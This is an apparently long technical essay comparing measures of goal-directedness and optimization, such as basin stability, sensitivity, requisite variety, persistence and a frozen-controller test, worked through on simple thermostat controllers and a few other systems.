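MEG averages over the readings a controller receives. If the test room never started at the setpoint, the relay would score 0.98 bits and the half-gain controller 0.60, the reverse of their usual order. If the room always started at the setpoint, the heater that stays off would get the maximum of 2.32 bits, and the relay, which heats the room unnecessarily, would get −1.32 on the signed scale.

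The faulty planner that does nothing when the room is two degrees too warm is a more troubling case. It scores 2.32 bits, the same as the working planner, in a room that never gets that warm, so an analyst who tested it only in winter would see no sign of the fault. It scores 0.09 bits in a room that always starts two degrees too warm.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests computing MEG after deliberately changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do when they look for agents. A goal that the system really pursues should still predict its behaviour after the change, unlike one that merely happened to fit. The paper leaves this to future work. For a room controller, the obvious changes to try are an open window, a colder day or a weaker heater.

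## The range of disturbances a controller can withstand

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by how it responds to changes like these. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Here the system is the room, the heater and the thermostat together.

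A program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly correcting an estimate still ends with the right answer if somebody overwrites the estimate while it is running. Most programs would crash or print a wrong number after such a change. Billiard balls rolling around a table don't recover from disturbances in this way, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

### From a definition to a score

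Flint describes robustness as the number of ways one can disturb a system, and how strongly, without changing where it ends up. The essay gives no formula, but researchers who study ecosystems, power grids and machines have developed several. Lundström (2017), in *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures*, sets out a procedure that needs only a simulation. Adapted to a controller, it has five steps:

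1. Fix a target band and a time limit.
2. List the kinds of disturbance, such as single knocks, constant loads, sensor faults, delays, and weakened or reversed actuators.
3. Choose the sizes, and give each trial a weight. The weights add up to 1.
4. Run each trial. The system recovers if the error enters the band within the time limit and stays there.
5. Add up the weights of the trials from which it recovers.

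When the disturbances are shifts in the system's state, Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025) call this share "finite-time basin stability" in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*. Without the time limit, it is basin stability. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) describes that measure as allowing large temporary deviations as long as the system eventually returns.

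A system can recover from a large share of disturbances and still fail after a small one. Lundström illustrates this with three balls resting on three stands that have the same shape close to the ball. All three are equally stable by local measures, which are based only on how very small disturbances fade. One stand has a smaller basin than the others, so a random push is most likely to dislodge its ball. Another has a larger basin, but its ball rests near the edge, so a light push in the wrong direction can dislodge it. Lundström therefore also records the smallest disturbance from which the system fails to recover.

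In the test room, with a band of one degree either way and a limit of ten steps, the planner recovers from any single knock of up to 21 degrees. The half-gain controller recovers from knocks of up to 20 degrees, and the PI controller from only 6. The PI controller accumulates so much error on the way back that it overshoots, and after a knock of 6 degrees it takes the room to −5 before recovering. The relay fails even without a knock, because a room that starts at the setpoint swings between 0 and 2 forever.

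### A constant load

In the next case, the room starts at the setpoint on a warm day with a load of +1, so it gains one degree at every step.

| Controller | Errors, step by step | Long-run mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on | Grows without limit |
| Half-gain proportional | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 4 |
| Relay | 0, 3, 2, 1, then the same again | 3.5 |
| Planner | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
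| PI | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Planner that estimates the load | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The half-gain and PI controllers behave as they did on the earlier cold day, with the signs reversed. The half-gain controller needs a lasting error to keep cooling. It settles at 2 from the setpoint, but would stay at 3 if it started there. The PI controller can keep cooling when the present error is zero because it uses the accumulated error. Like the half-gain controller, the planner needs a lasting error, because it cools by one degree only when the error is 1. Its model doesn't include the load, so at every step it predicts that the next error will be 0, but the error stays at 1.

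A planner can remove this error by checking its predictions. If the last reading differs from what its model predicted, it takes the difference as its estimate of the load:

estimated load = present error − previous error − previous action

It then chooses the action that cancels the present error and the estimated load together. Substituting the estimate into that rule gives

action = previous action − present error − (present error − previous error)

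At each step, the planner subtracts the present error and the latest change in the error from its previous action. If the system starts at the setpoint, the action is therefore minus the sum of the accumulated error, which is an integral term, and the present error, which is a proportional term. This makes the planner a PI controller with both gains equal to 1, twice those of the PI controller in the table.

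The two designs differ once the heater reaches its limit. In the earlier windup example, the PI controller overshot by eight degrees. From the same error of −6, the planner that estimates the load goes to −4, −2 and 0 and stops, because it allows for what the heater actually delivered. But it also treats a single knock as a load. After a knock of one degree, it cools by two, reaches −1 and has to come back, while the planner without an estimate would have gone straight to 0.

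### Where the heater sets the limit

No controller can hold this room against a load above 2. With a load of 3, the error grows by one degree per step even at full cooling, whatever rule the controller uses. At a load of exactly 2, full cooling stops the error from growing but cannot reduce it. The error stays at 2 degrees with the planner and the PI controller, and at 4 degrees with the relay and the half-gain controller.

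If the score is the largest load under which the error stops growing, then every controller except the heater that stays off scores 2. This score measures the heater's strength. With a heater-cooler twice as strong, the same PI rule returns the room to the setpoint in nine steps under a load of 3.

To score the rule, an analyst must compare it with the best any rule could do with the same heater, much as Everitt and colleagues divide an AI system's performance by what its abilities allow. With a band of one degree and whole-number loads, the best possible result is 1, because a load of 2 pushes the room out of the band before any controller can react. A controller with advance information about the load could do better. The planner and the PI controller reach the limit of 1, but the half-gain controller doesn't.

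### Twelve trials and their weights

The following list is one possible choice of trials. Each kind of disturbance has a warm and a cold version, making twelve trials.

- **Knock:** the room starts four degrees off.
- **Load:** the room starts at the setpoint and gains or loses one degree per step.
- **Sensor:** the room starts at the setpoint, but the thermometer reads two degrees too high or too low.
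- **Delay:** every action takes effect one step late, and the room starts four degrees off.
- **Weak:** the heater-cooler delivers at most one degree per step, and the room starts four degrees off.
- **Reversed:** the heater-cooler heats when it should cool and cools when it should heat, and the room starts four degrees off.

The table counts recoveries to within one degree in ten steps.

| Controller | Knock | Load | Sensor | Delay | Weak | Reversed | Total of 12 |
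|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain proportional | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Planner | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| PI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Relay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Heater off | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The half-gain controller ranks first because it responds weakly. When the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the planner and the PI controller bring the reading to 0 and leave the room two degrees too cold. The half-gain controller leaves it only one degree too cold, which is inside the band. With a delay, the temperature swings between 2 and −2 under the planner, and it swings more and more widely under the PI controller. The relay does better with a weak heater than with a good one because the temperature then swings between 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 2. Estimating the load doesn't change which trials the planner recovers from.

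With equal weights, the half-gain controller scores 67 percent and the planner 50. If loads carry half the total weight and the other five kinds of disturbance share the rest equally, the planner scores 70 percent and the half-gain controller 40. The half-gain controller scores higher whenever sensor faults and delays together weigh more than loads. Both sets of weights are defensible, since loads are the main disturbance in a house with large windows and a new thermometer but not in an old system with a faulty sensor.

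The scores also depend on the width of the band and the time limit. With a band of two degrees, the half-gain controller and the planner both score 10, the PI controller scores 8 and the relay scores 6. With the original band but a limit of five steps, the PI controller's score falls from 6 to 2, because it needs six steps to settle after a knock and ten with the weak heater.

### Why no controller wins on every list

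Control theory explains part of this pattern. Suppose that sun and cloud alternately push the room's temperature up and down in a regular rhythm. Feedback multiplies the size of that swing by a factor that depends on the rhythm, and engineers call this factor the sensitivity, S. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, derive the rule that limits it for controllers that act in steps. If the system is stable without feedback,

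∫ ln |S| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from 0 to 2π. Wherever a controller makes swings smaller, it has to make others larger. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing the surface down in one place makes it rise in another.

The integral is also zero for the test room, whose error neither grows nor fades by itself. The next table gives the sensitivity for versions of the controllers without rounding or power limits.

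| One full swing takes | Half-gain | Planner | Planner that estimates the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 12 steps | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 6 steps | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 steps | 1.26 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 2 steps | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The planner that estimates the load almost eliminates slow swings but quadruples the fastest ones, because at each step it corrects for a push that has already reversed. A heater that stays off has a sensitivity of 1 at every frequency, so it is the best of the four against fast swings. An analyst who tests only slow disturbances, as people tend to do with room heating, will rank the controllers in the opposite order from one who tests only fast disturbances.

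The limit is stricter for systems that are unstable without control. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example of a magnetic levitation system in which one part of the deviation grows by a factor of 1.22 at every step. The integral must then equal 2π ln 1.22, or about 1.26, so the increases have to outweigh the reductions. Special designs can make the reductions outweigh the increases. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) proves that the integral is negative for a controller with built-in time delays, which targets disturbances that nearly repeat.

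Another limit concerns the number of different responses. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, called it the law of requisite variety. If a controller reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, they lead to two different results, so blocking every disturbance completely takes at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

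V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, which one can measure as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. D stands for the disturbances, R for the controller's responses and E for the results. K is the variety removed by passive buffering, such as thick walls in a room.

With no buffering, a relay with two actions and five possible starting errors must produce at least 5/2 different final errors, which rounds up to three. It produces four. The half-gain controller uses three actions, so its lower limit is two, but it produces three. The planner uses five actions and produces one.

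However, variety is only the number of different results, regardless of how good they are. A rule with the half-gain controller's three actions could reduce the final errors to two values, −1 and 1, by moving the room away from the setpoint whenever it starts there. The results would be less varied, but the mean squared error would rise from 0.8 to 1.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply the law to AI agents and add that a controller must also be able to tell situations apart. Its limit is the number of responses it has or the number of situations it can distinguish, whichever is smaller. A thermostat that follows a fixed rule and whose only sensor is a contact, either open or closed, can use at most two power levels, however many the heater offers.

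### A ball in a valley

The most common objection to the definition is that it is too broad. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and rolls back if somebody pushes it. Flint accepts this and calls the ball a weak optimizing system, because it withstands only changes in its position and speed. If somebody builds a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there. A system that also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can overcome the barrier too. Flint considers the difference between the two systems one of degree.

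On the twelve trials, a room with no controller can get a higher degree than any controller. A room with no heater, whose error halves by itself at each step, rounded toward zero, would recover from the knocks in two steps but fail the loads. It would pass all the other trials, because they involve a faulty thermometer or a reversed heater and it has neither. Its total would be 10 out of 12.

Flint noticed that adding the robot makes the system withstand more obstacles but also creates new ways to break it, since changing one bit in the robot's memory may disable it or reverse its goal. An analyst who lists many faults in the controller will therefore favour systems that have no controller. To reward control, the list needs disturbances that a passive system can't absorb. Loads are the only such disturbances here, and the planner and the PI controller pass both load trials while the self-correcting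 room fails them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment on *The ground of optimization* that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the environment into an optimizing system for that task. By this test, a thermostat gets no credit in a room that already corrects itself. In the original room, the half-gain controller adds six recoveries to those of a heater that stays off. The planner also adds six, but fails the two sensor trials that the switched-off heater passes.

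Another commenter pointed out that a black hole in the middle of a galaxy meets the definition too. Flint agreed and replied that the definition is not yet a good account of agency.

### Attractors and the size of the target

A critical review of the essay argued that it restates the standard idea of an attractor, a set of states that a dynamical system approaches from many starting points and stays close to after small disturbances. The review added that "despite perturbations" is redundant, because the system will return after any push that leaves it inside the attractor's basin, the set of states that lead to the attractor. Flint had said in the essay that an optimizing system is a dynamical system with one or more attractors, so the disagreement is mainly about how much the new name adds.

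The review's point about redundancy holds for single knocks. In the test room, a four-degree knock is equivalent to starting four degrees off, at least for a controller without memory. A load or a reversed heater is different because it changes how the room moves from one state to the next. The point also holds for these disturbances if the weather and the wiring are counted as parts of the state, but the basin is then no longer a simple range of temperatures.

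The attractor view does suggest a way to grade systems, by the size of the target relative to the basin. Flint gave this as a measure of the degree of optimization when a commenter asked about a rock in a box, which stays wherever somebody puts it. If every position counts as a target, the rock always reaches one, but Flint said it scores zero because the target and the basin are the same size.

In the test room, the planner brings 43 starting errors, from −21 to 21, into a band of three within ten steps, so it scores log₂(43/3), or 3.84 bits. The half-gain controller scores 3.77 bits and the PI controller 2.12. Irrelevant state can inflate these scores. If the thermostat had a spare memory cell with 256 possible values and reset it to zero at every step, its basin would be 256 times as large and its target no larger, so its score would rise by 8 bits. A commenter on the essay raised the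 general problem and doubted that any choice of configuration space could fully avoid it.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes the definition exact for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern is robust for a target within a set of surroundings if it reaches the target in every one of them. The degree of optimization is higher when the pattern is robust to more surroundings or for a narrower target. The size of either set could be measured by counting patterns, counting live cells or using the length of the shortest description, but none of these is clearly correct, and the essay leaves the choice open. According to *draft the optimization toolbox*, there is probably no single intuitive measure of robustness, since a system can change along so many dimensions.

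The Game of Life essay also distinguishes reaching a target from staying there. This matters for the relay, which reaches the exact setpoint from any even starting error but leaves it at the next step. The essay also suggests that robustness may conflict with being easy to redirect. A large dial makes a thermostat easy to set to a new temperature, but it also lets a child defeat the thermostat by playing with the dial.

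### Persistence and plasticity

In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff argued that a goal-directed system must vary its behaviour to reach its target. Ernest Nagel later named two features that such systems share. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from different starting points. A ball in a bowl shows both, but Nagel excluded it because it has no separate parts that respond to one another. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) builds on these two features and adds that goal-directedness in this sense requires no intention.

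Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both features into numbers. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the number of all moves, and R is the share of moves that would go towards the goal by chance. Random movement scores 0 and a direct approach scores 1. For plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a straight line and divide 1 by its slope. A system that always takes the shortest path has a slope of 1 and so a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of distance adds four metres to the path, plasticity is 0.25.

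They tested the measures on bacteria swimming towards a chemical that attracts them. With positions recorded every half second, persistence was only about 0.04 over most of the channel. The bacteria swim in straight runs and turn in a random direction after each one. Their runs are longer when the concentration is rising, so they make progress through a very slight bias towards the chemical.

Lee and McShea say that their measures also work for movement through other kinds of space, and give the temperature of a house with a thermostat as an example. In the test room with no load, the planner, the PI controller and the relay all bring any even starting error straight to 0. All three score 1 for both persistence and plasticity. The measures can't separate them because Lee and McShea's basic model stops when the system reaches the goal, although most of a controller's work comes after that.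 The model therefore leaves out the PI controller's overshoot and the relay's endless swings.

A thermostat's persistence is thus 25 times that of a bacterium, but this reflects the quiet room more than the thermostat. Lee and McShea stress that persistence depends on local conditions, and they set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed. They also argue that goal-directedness may combine partly independent qualities. In their example, a person who keeps taking tiny zigzag steps towards a goal is persistent but not very plastic, while a person who mostly drifts but occasionally goes straight for it is plastic but not very persistent.

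### Environments the controller doesn't know

The review that compared optimizing systems with attractors objected, more seriously, that the definition leaves out learning. It argued that an agent can steer many different environments towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Neither a ball nor a thermostat with a fixed rule can do this. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimizing systems, but the review objected that the essay doesn't explain the difference.

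The reversed heater is a small example of an unknown environment, and every controller in the table fails it. Ashby proposed a design for such cases, which he called ultrastability. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a fast inner loop handles routine disturbances, and a slow outer loop changes how the system regulates when the inner loop keeps failing. In the test room, the outer loop could swap heating and cooling whenever the error has grown for two steps in a row.

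With this addition, the planner in the reversed trial takes the room from 4 degrees to 6 and 8, swaps, and then brings it back through 6, 4 and 2 to 0. It recovers within the time limit, and its total rises from 6 to 8, matching the half-gain controller's. But under a load of 3, the instruction does harm. The error grows whatever the planner does, so after two steps it swaps and begins to heat a room that is already too warm.

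## Removing a small disturbance: the frozen-controller test

A controller's score for surviving disturbances depends on which disturbances the analyst lists. J Bostock wanted a definition of optimization useful for AI safety and proposed measuring how much of a single, very small disturbance a controller removes. Bostock also ran the test on a simulated thermostat. Published work on the other measures does not seem to include a thermostat simulation.

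The test has four steps:

1. Run the system undisturbed and record the controller's actions.
2. Nudge one quantity slightly, such as the starting temperature, and run the system again with the controller free to respond.
3. Repeat the nudged run, but make the controller take the actions recorded in step 1.
4. Measure how far each nudged run ends from the undisturbed one, and compare the two deviations.

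score = −ln | deviation with the controller responding / deviation with its actions frozen |

The score is in nats. A controller that halves the deviation scores 0.69, one whose response makes no difference scores zero, and one that enlarges the deviation scores below zero. The exact definition takes the limit as the nudge shrinks to zero.

Freezing a heater holds its output constant rather than switching it off. If a thermostat is running a heater at 1,000 watts to hold a room at 20 °C, the frozen heater stays at 1,000 watts. Bostock wanted to avoid comparisons with a missing or inactive controller because the answer depends on which "null" action is chosen, as it does for optimization power.

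Bostock also wanted to avoid probabilities, which an earlier version of the measure had used. That version compared the spread of a system's next states when the thermostat's setting matched the room's temperature with the spread when the two were unrelated. A simple three-setting thermostat reduced the spread by 1.1 bits, and one that eased off just before the temperature changed reduced it by 2.2 bits. But the result depended on the starting probabilities, and the simple thermostat scored zero when every combination of setting and temperature was equally likely at the start.

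In the frozen-controller test, a heater that stays off scores zero in every room, even a room that returns to the setpoint by itself, because the room behaves the same way in both nudged runs. A bottle cap also scores zero if the analyst freezes its position. The test therefore comes close to the measure Demski thought somebody could invent, one that would be low for bottle caps and high for thermostats.

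### The simulated thermostat

Bostock's thermostat reads the temperature one step late and corrects a fixed fraction k of the error it reads:

next error = present error − k × previous error

The room started at 35 degrees with a setpoint of 25, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps with k = 0.01. Bostock then raised the starting temperature by 0.001 degrees. This difference faded when the thermostat could respond, but when its actions were frozen, the room stayed 0.001 degrees warmer throughout. Bostock plotted the score without giving a final figure, but the equation puts it at about 10.1 nats, which means one part in 25,000 of the extra 0.001 degrees remains.

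Changing the size of the nudge did not affect the score, and neither did adding regular temperature swings, even very large ones. Bostock attributed this to the thermostat being "very mathematically pure". Its response is exactly proportional to the error and has no upper limit, so the swings add the same amount to all three runs and cancel out. Doubling k to 0.02 doubled the score, to about 20.6 nats by the same calculation.

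### How the gain changes the score

The formula is simpler for the test room, where the controller reads the present error. As shown earlier, a proportional controller without rounding or power limits multiplies the error by 1 − k at each step, and it does the same to a nudge. If the actions are frozen, the nudge keeps its size. The score is therefore

−ln |1 − k| nats per step

The half-gain controller scores 0.69 nats per step. The planner's rule, u = −x, has a gain of 1 and removes the whole nudge in one step, so it has no finite score. A controller with a gain above 1 overcorrects. A gain of 1.5 turns a nudge of +1 into −0.5, so it scores the same as a gain of 0.5. At a gain of 2, the nudge changes sign at every step without shrinking, and above 2 it grows.

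Engineers find the same boundaries when they design control loops. Hartz (2019), in *Analyzing System Behavior*, derives them for a robot that must stop at a chosen distance from a wall. Hartz then delays the robot's sensor by one step, which gives the same equation as Bostock's thermostat. The delayed system recovers fastest at a gain of only 0.25, and higher gains make it oscillate.

| Gain | Nudge left after one step, no delay | Score per step, no delay (nats) | Long-run score per step, one-step delay (nats) |
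|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | No finite score | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.69 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.41 | −0.46 |

Bostock's finding that doubling the gain doubles the score therefore holds only for small gains. In the same thermostat, raising the gain from 0.25 to 0.5 would halve the score, and any gain above 1 would make it negative. At the lowest gain in the table, the delay helps because the controller responds to an older and larger error.

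Oscillation also makes the score depend on when the observer looks. With a delay and a gain of 1, the deviation after a one-degree nudge runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats. The score is infinite at every third step and zero at the others. The last column of the table avoids this by using the rate at which the oscillation's amplitude grows or shrinks.

The score doesn't depend on the setpoint, so a thermostat that holds a room at 15 °C when its owner wants 20 °C scores as well as a correctly set one. Reversed wiring does change the score, because it makes the planner double every nudge, which gives −0.69 nats per step.

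### Nudging the load instead of the temperature

Bostock's measure always concerns the effect of one chosen quantity on another, and the choice can change the ranking. An analyst could nudge the load in the test room by making the day slightly warmer. With frozen actions, the extra warmth adds up at every step, so after ten steps the deviation is ten times the nudge.

The half-gain controller limits the deviation to about twice the nudge, and the planner limits it to the size of the nudge. The PI controller, again without rounding, brings it down to a sixteenth of the nudge. These are the scores after ten steps, in nats:

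| Controller | Nudge to the starting temperature | Nudge to the load |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | No finite score | 2.30 |
| Half-gain proportional | 6.93 | 1.61 |
| PI | 3.47 | 5.08 |
| Heater off | 0 | 0 |

The PI controller's integral term accumulates past error, which lets the controller cancel a sustained load. After a single brief disturbance, the same term makes it perform worse, because it keeps correcting for an error that has gone.

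### Relays and the width of the switching band

A relay responds to an error of 3.001 degrees as it does to an error of 3 degrees. A small nudge doesn't change its action, so the whole nudge remains and the score is zero. At the switching point, however, a tiny nudge reverses the action. If the test room starts at 0, the relay heats it by two degrees, but if the room starts slightly above 0, the relay cools it by two. The nudge becomes a difference of almost four degrees, and as the nudge shrinks, the score falls towards minus infinity. Rounded controllers jump in the same way, so the calculations above leave out rounding.

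The score becomes finite again if the switch is spread over a narrow band around the setpoint. Bostock reached such a design by starting with the proportional thermostat and limiting its power, because a real thermostat can't heat or cool without limit. Its power is proportional to the error inside the band and at its maximum outside. The narrower the band, the more this thermostat behaves like a relay. A room that starts far from the setpoint gets a score of zero until it reaches the band, and rooms that start inside the band get the highest scores.

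To get one figure for the whole thermostat, Bostock took the share of the nudge that the controller removes and added it up over all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees. The setpoint was 25 and each run lasted 10 time units.

| Half-width of the band (degrees) | Full power (degrees per unit of time) | Total removed (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19.961 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 19.611 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.980 |

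The total is roughly proportional to the power and hardly changes when the band is halved. Bostock gives it as approximately 2pt, where p is the full power and t the running time, and this is how much the range of possible temperatures shrinks. At a power of 1 and a running time of 10, a room that starts at 45 degrees cools to 35 and one that starts at 5 warms to 15, so the range shrinks from 40 degrees to 20.

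The total is finite for a relay, but it depends on the heater's power limit, not on the control rule. With the test room's limit of two degrees per step, the planner removes all of a nudge when the starting error is between −2 and 2, for a total of 4 degrees. The half-gain controller removes half of a nudge over a range twice as wide, which also comes to 4. A relay with a band of one degree on either side of the setpoint only reverses a nudge inside the band, without shrinking it, but it also gets 4 because the calculation treats turning +1 into −1 as removing two degrees.

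### Negative and complex scores in the Lorenz system

Bostock next tried the measure on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Its three equations describe how three quantities, a, b and c, change one another over time. None of these quantities is a controller, so Bostock froze one of them, a, and tested what happened.

With one setting of the equations, all three quantities fade to zero, but a still had a negative score after a nudge to b because it slows the recovery. Close to zero, the nudge fades at a rate of 1 per unit of time if a is frozen. If a can respond, it pushes b further in the direction of the nudge, and the rate drops to about 0.18. The negative score doesn't contradict *Defining optimization*, which counts any system that settles into one state as an optimizer, because the frozen-controller test scores only one part's contribution to the settling.

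A nudge to c made the score a complex number. For a short time, the deviation was positive in one of the nudged runs and negative in the other, so the ratio of the two deviations was negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is complex. An ordinary proportional controller has the same problem at a gain of 1.5, where the ratio after one step is −0.5. Taking the absolute value, as the formula at the start of this section does, keeps the score real but treats overshooting by half the same as stopping halfway.

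When the equations were set to produce chaos, the scores fluctuated wildly and mostly drifted downwards, since small differences in a chaotic system tend to grow. But the scores stayed roughly the same when Bostock made the nudge ten times smaller, which suggests the measure is still defined in the chaotic case.

### The sensitivity function

The sensitivity S, which the waterbed effect limits, is also a comparison between a system with feedback and the same system without it. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, gives its formula:

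S = 1 / (1 + PC)

P describes how the process responds to the actuator, and C describes how the controller responds to the error. Both depend on the frequency of the disturbance. For the test room with a proportional controller,

|S| = |e^(iω) − 1| / |e^(iω) − 1 + k|

where ω is the frequency in radians per step. If a disturbance reverses at every step, e^(iω) is −1, which gives the half-gain controller the sensitivity of 2/1.5, or 1.33, in the earlier table.

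Taking −ln |S| puts sensitivity on the same scale as Bostock's score. For a swing that takes 24 steps, the planner scores 1.34 nats and the half-gain controller 0.71. For a swing that reverses at every step, the planner scores −0.69 and the half-gain controller −0.29. Testing with a single knock to the temperature doesn't reveal the planner's weakness against rapid swings, because its score on that test is unlimited.

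The sensitivity function covers every frequency at once, but it assumes that responses are proportional to disturbances. Bostock's test needs only a small disturbance to one run, so it also applies to systems whose response varies from state to state, such as a heater with a power limit, but the score describes only that run and nearby ones.

The two measures are especially close in a room where the controller acts continuously and without delay. Suppose the error shrinks at a rate k with feedback and stays constant without it. The frozen-controller score is then k nats per unit of time. Åström's formula for the total of ln |S| over all frequencies gives −πk/2, which is also proportional to the gain. Emami-Naeini and de Roover explain such totals by the difference in speed between the system with and without feedback, and in this room Bostock's score is exactly that difference.

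The agreement doesn't extend to every system. Chen's *2 principles of feedback design* gives the conditions under which the total is zero. One is that the loop's response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. A loop with a heater that takes time to warm up can meet them. Feedback then speeds up the room's slow recovery but slows down the heater's fast one by the same amount. Bostock's score can still be positive, because after a while only the slowest-fading part of the nudge matters.

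### A similar test on robots

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) ran a similar pair of tests on simulated robots that had learned tasks from demonstrations. Such robots often plan a "chunk" of several movements and carry it out before planning again. Goyal added a small error to one movement and measured how fast the resulting deviation grew or shrank, once with the remaining movements replayed as planned and once with the robot replanning at every step.

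Deviations rarely shrank clearly in either case. The results also depended on how long Goyal tracked the deviations, because most of the growth came in the first few steps. In demonstrations of a lifting task, a replayed error clearly grew in 21 percent of states over 24 steps, but in 70 percent over the first eight.

Goyal reports the two rates separately, while Bostock's score depends only on the difference between them. If a deviation grows by 3 percent per step when the robot replays its movements and stays constant when it replans, Bostock's formula gives replanning a positive score of 0.03 nats per step, although the robot never recovers from the error. Goyal found that replanning often stopped the deviation from growing but rarely made it shrink.

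## When planning and reacting receive the same score

The planner in the test room tries five actions in a model and takes the one with the best predicted result. A proportional controller with a gain of 1 only reverses the sign of the reading. Both apply u = −x, or full power when the error exceeds two degrees, so an observer who sees only readings and actions can't tell which of them is running the heater.

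Any measure that uses only those readings and actions must give the two controllers the same score. The full-gain controller therefore gets the same scores the planner got earlier, from optimization power to the frozen-controller test. A longer record or a better formula wouldn't help, because the input would still be the same for both.

A record could include a controller's computing time and electricity use as well as its readings and actions. These might reveal planning, because a planner that has five possible actions at each step and tries every sequence compares five plans when it looks one step ahead and almost ten million when it looks ten steps ahead. McGregor and colleagues note that their purely behavioural framework leaves out patterns of delay and error. But a planner with a fast processor, or with its answers stored in advance, would show no delay.

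### Why planners often reduce to simple rules

The result from the test room holds for linear-quadratic control in general, where the model is linear, the planner minimizes a sum of squared errors and squared actions, and the actuator never reaches its limit. Under these conditions, the first action of the best plan is always a fixed multiple of the present error.

The test room without rounding or power limits shows why. Suppose that using u degrees of heating or cooling costs 2u². A planner that looks one step ahead minimises

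(x + u)² + 2u²

and the best action is −x/3. If it looks two steps ahead, it has to allow for the cost of the second step, which is two thirds of the square of the first step's error when the second action is the best one. It therefore minimises

(5/3)(x + u)² + 2u²

and the best first action is −5x/11. The same calculation gives the gain for longer horizons:

| Steps the planner looks ahead | Gain of the equivalent proportional controller |
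|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.455 |
| 3 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.497 |
| No limit | 0.5 |

An engineer can work out the gain once, install a proportional controller and remove the planner. Random disturbances that average zero don't change the gain, although they increase the penalty being minimized.

Power limits make the rule more complicated, but the controller still doesn't need to search. With a limit of two degrees per step, the planner that looks two steps ahead applies −5x/11 for errors of up to 4.4 degrees and full power beyond that. For larger systems with linear models, quadratic costs and linear limits, the best first action is given by a set of such formulas, each valid in its own region of states. In explicit model predictive control, an engineer computes the regions and formulas beforehand and stores them in the controller, which then only has to look up the region containing the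 current state and apply its formula. The number of regions can grow very fast with the horizon and the number of limits, so the method suits small systems that need quick answers.

Even a relay can be a perfect planner's rule. Suppose a trolley stands four metres short of a mark, and its motor can accelerate it by up to one metre per second per second in either direction. The fastest way to stop at the mark is to accelerate fully for two seconds and then brake fully for two. A relay does exactly this if it switches according to the sign of

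e + v|v| / 2

where e is the trolley's position minus the mark and v is its velocity. The motor pushes forwards while this quantity is negative and backwards once it becomes positive. After two seconds e is −2 and v is 2, so the quantity is zero and the relay switches. Full-power switching of this kind is the fastest control for many systems with limited actuators. The relay in the test room performs badly because its rule doesn't suit the room, and its on/off action alone is no evidence that nobody planned it.

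### A disturbance announced in advance

To separate the planner from the full-gain controller, an analyst has to provide something that only the planner can use, such as advance notice of a disturbance. For example, the room starts at the setpoint, and at step 1 somebody announces that a window will open at step 2 and cool the room by four degrees.

The test room's planner needs two additions here because its original model omits disturbances and looks only one step ahead. The table shows what each addition contributes.

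| Controller | Errors after steps 1 to 4 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full-gain proportional, or the original planner | 0, −4, −2, 0 | 20 |
| Planner with the forecast, looking one step ahead | 0, −2, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Planner with the forecast, looking two steps ahead | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 2 |

The planner that looks two steps ahead preheats the room by one degree. It then heats at full power while the window is open, which leaves the room one degree too cold instead of four. Preheating by two degrees would avoid the later error, but the sum would be higher, at 4, because one error of two degrees adds more to it than two errors of one degree.

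Most of the improvement comes from the forecast, which lowers the sum from 20 to 4 even for a planner that only considers the current step. Looking further ahead lowers it by another 2.

A reactive rule can do equally well if it receives the forecast as an input. It needs a target for the next error, normally 0. If the disturbance announced for the following step is larger than the heater's two degrees, the target becomes half the excess, in the opposite direction. The rule is then

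u = target − present error − disturbance due now

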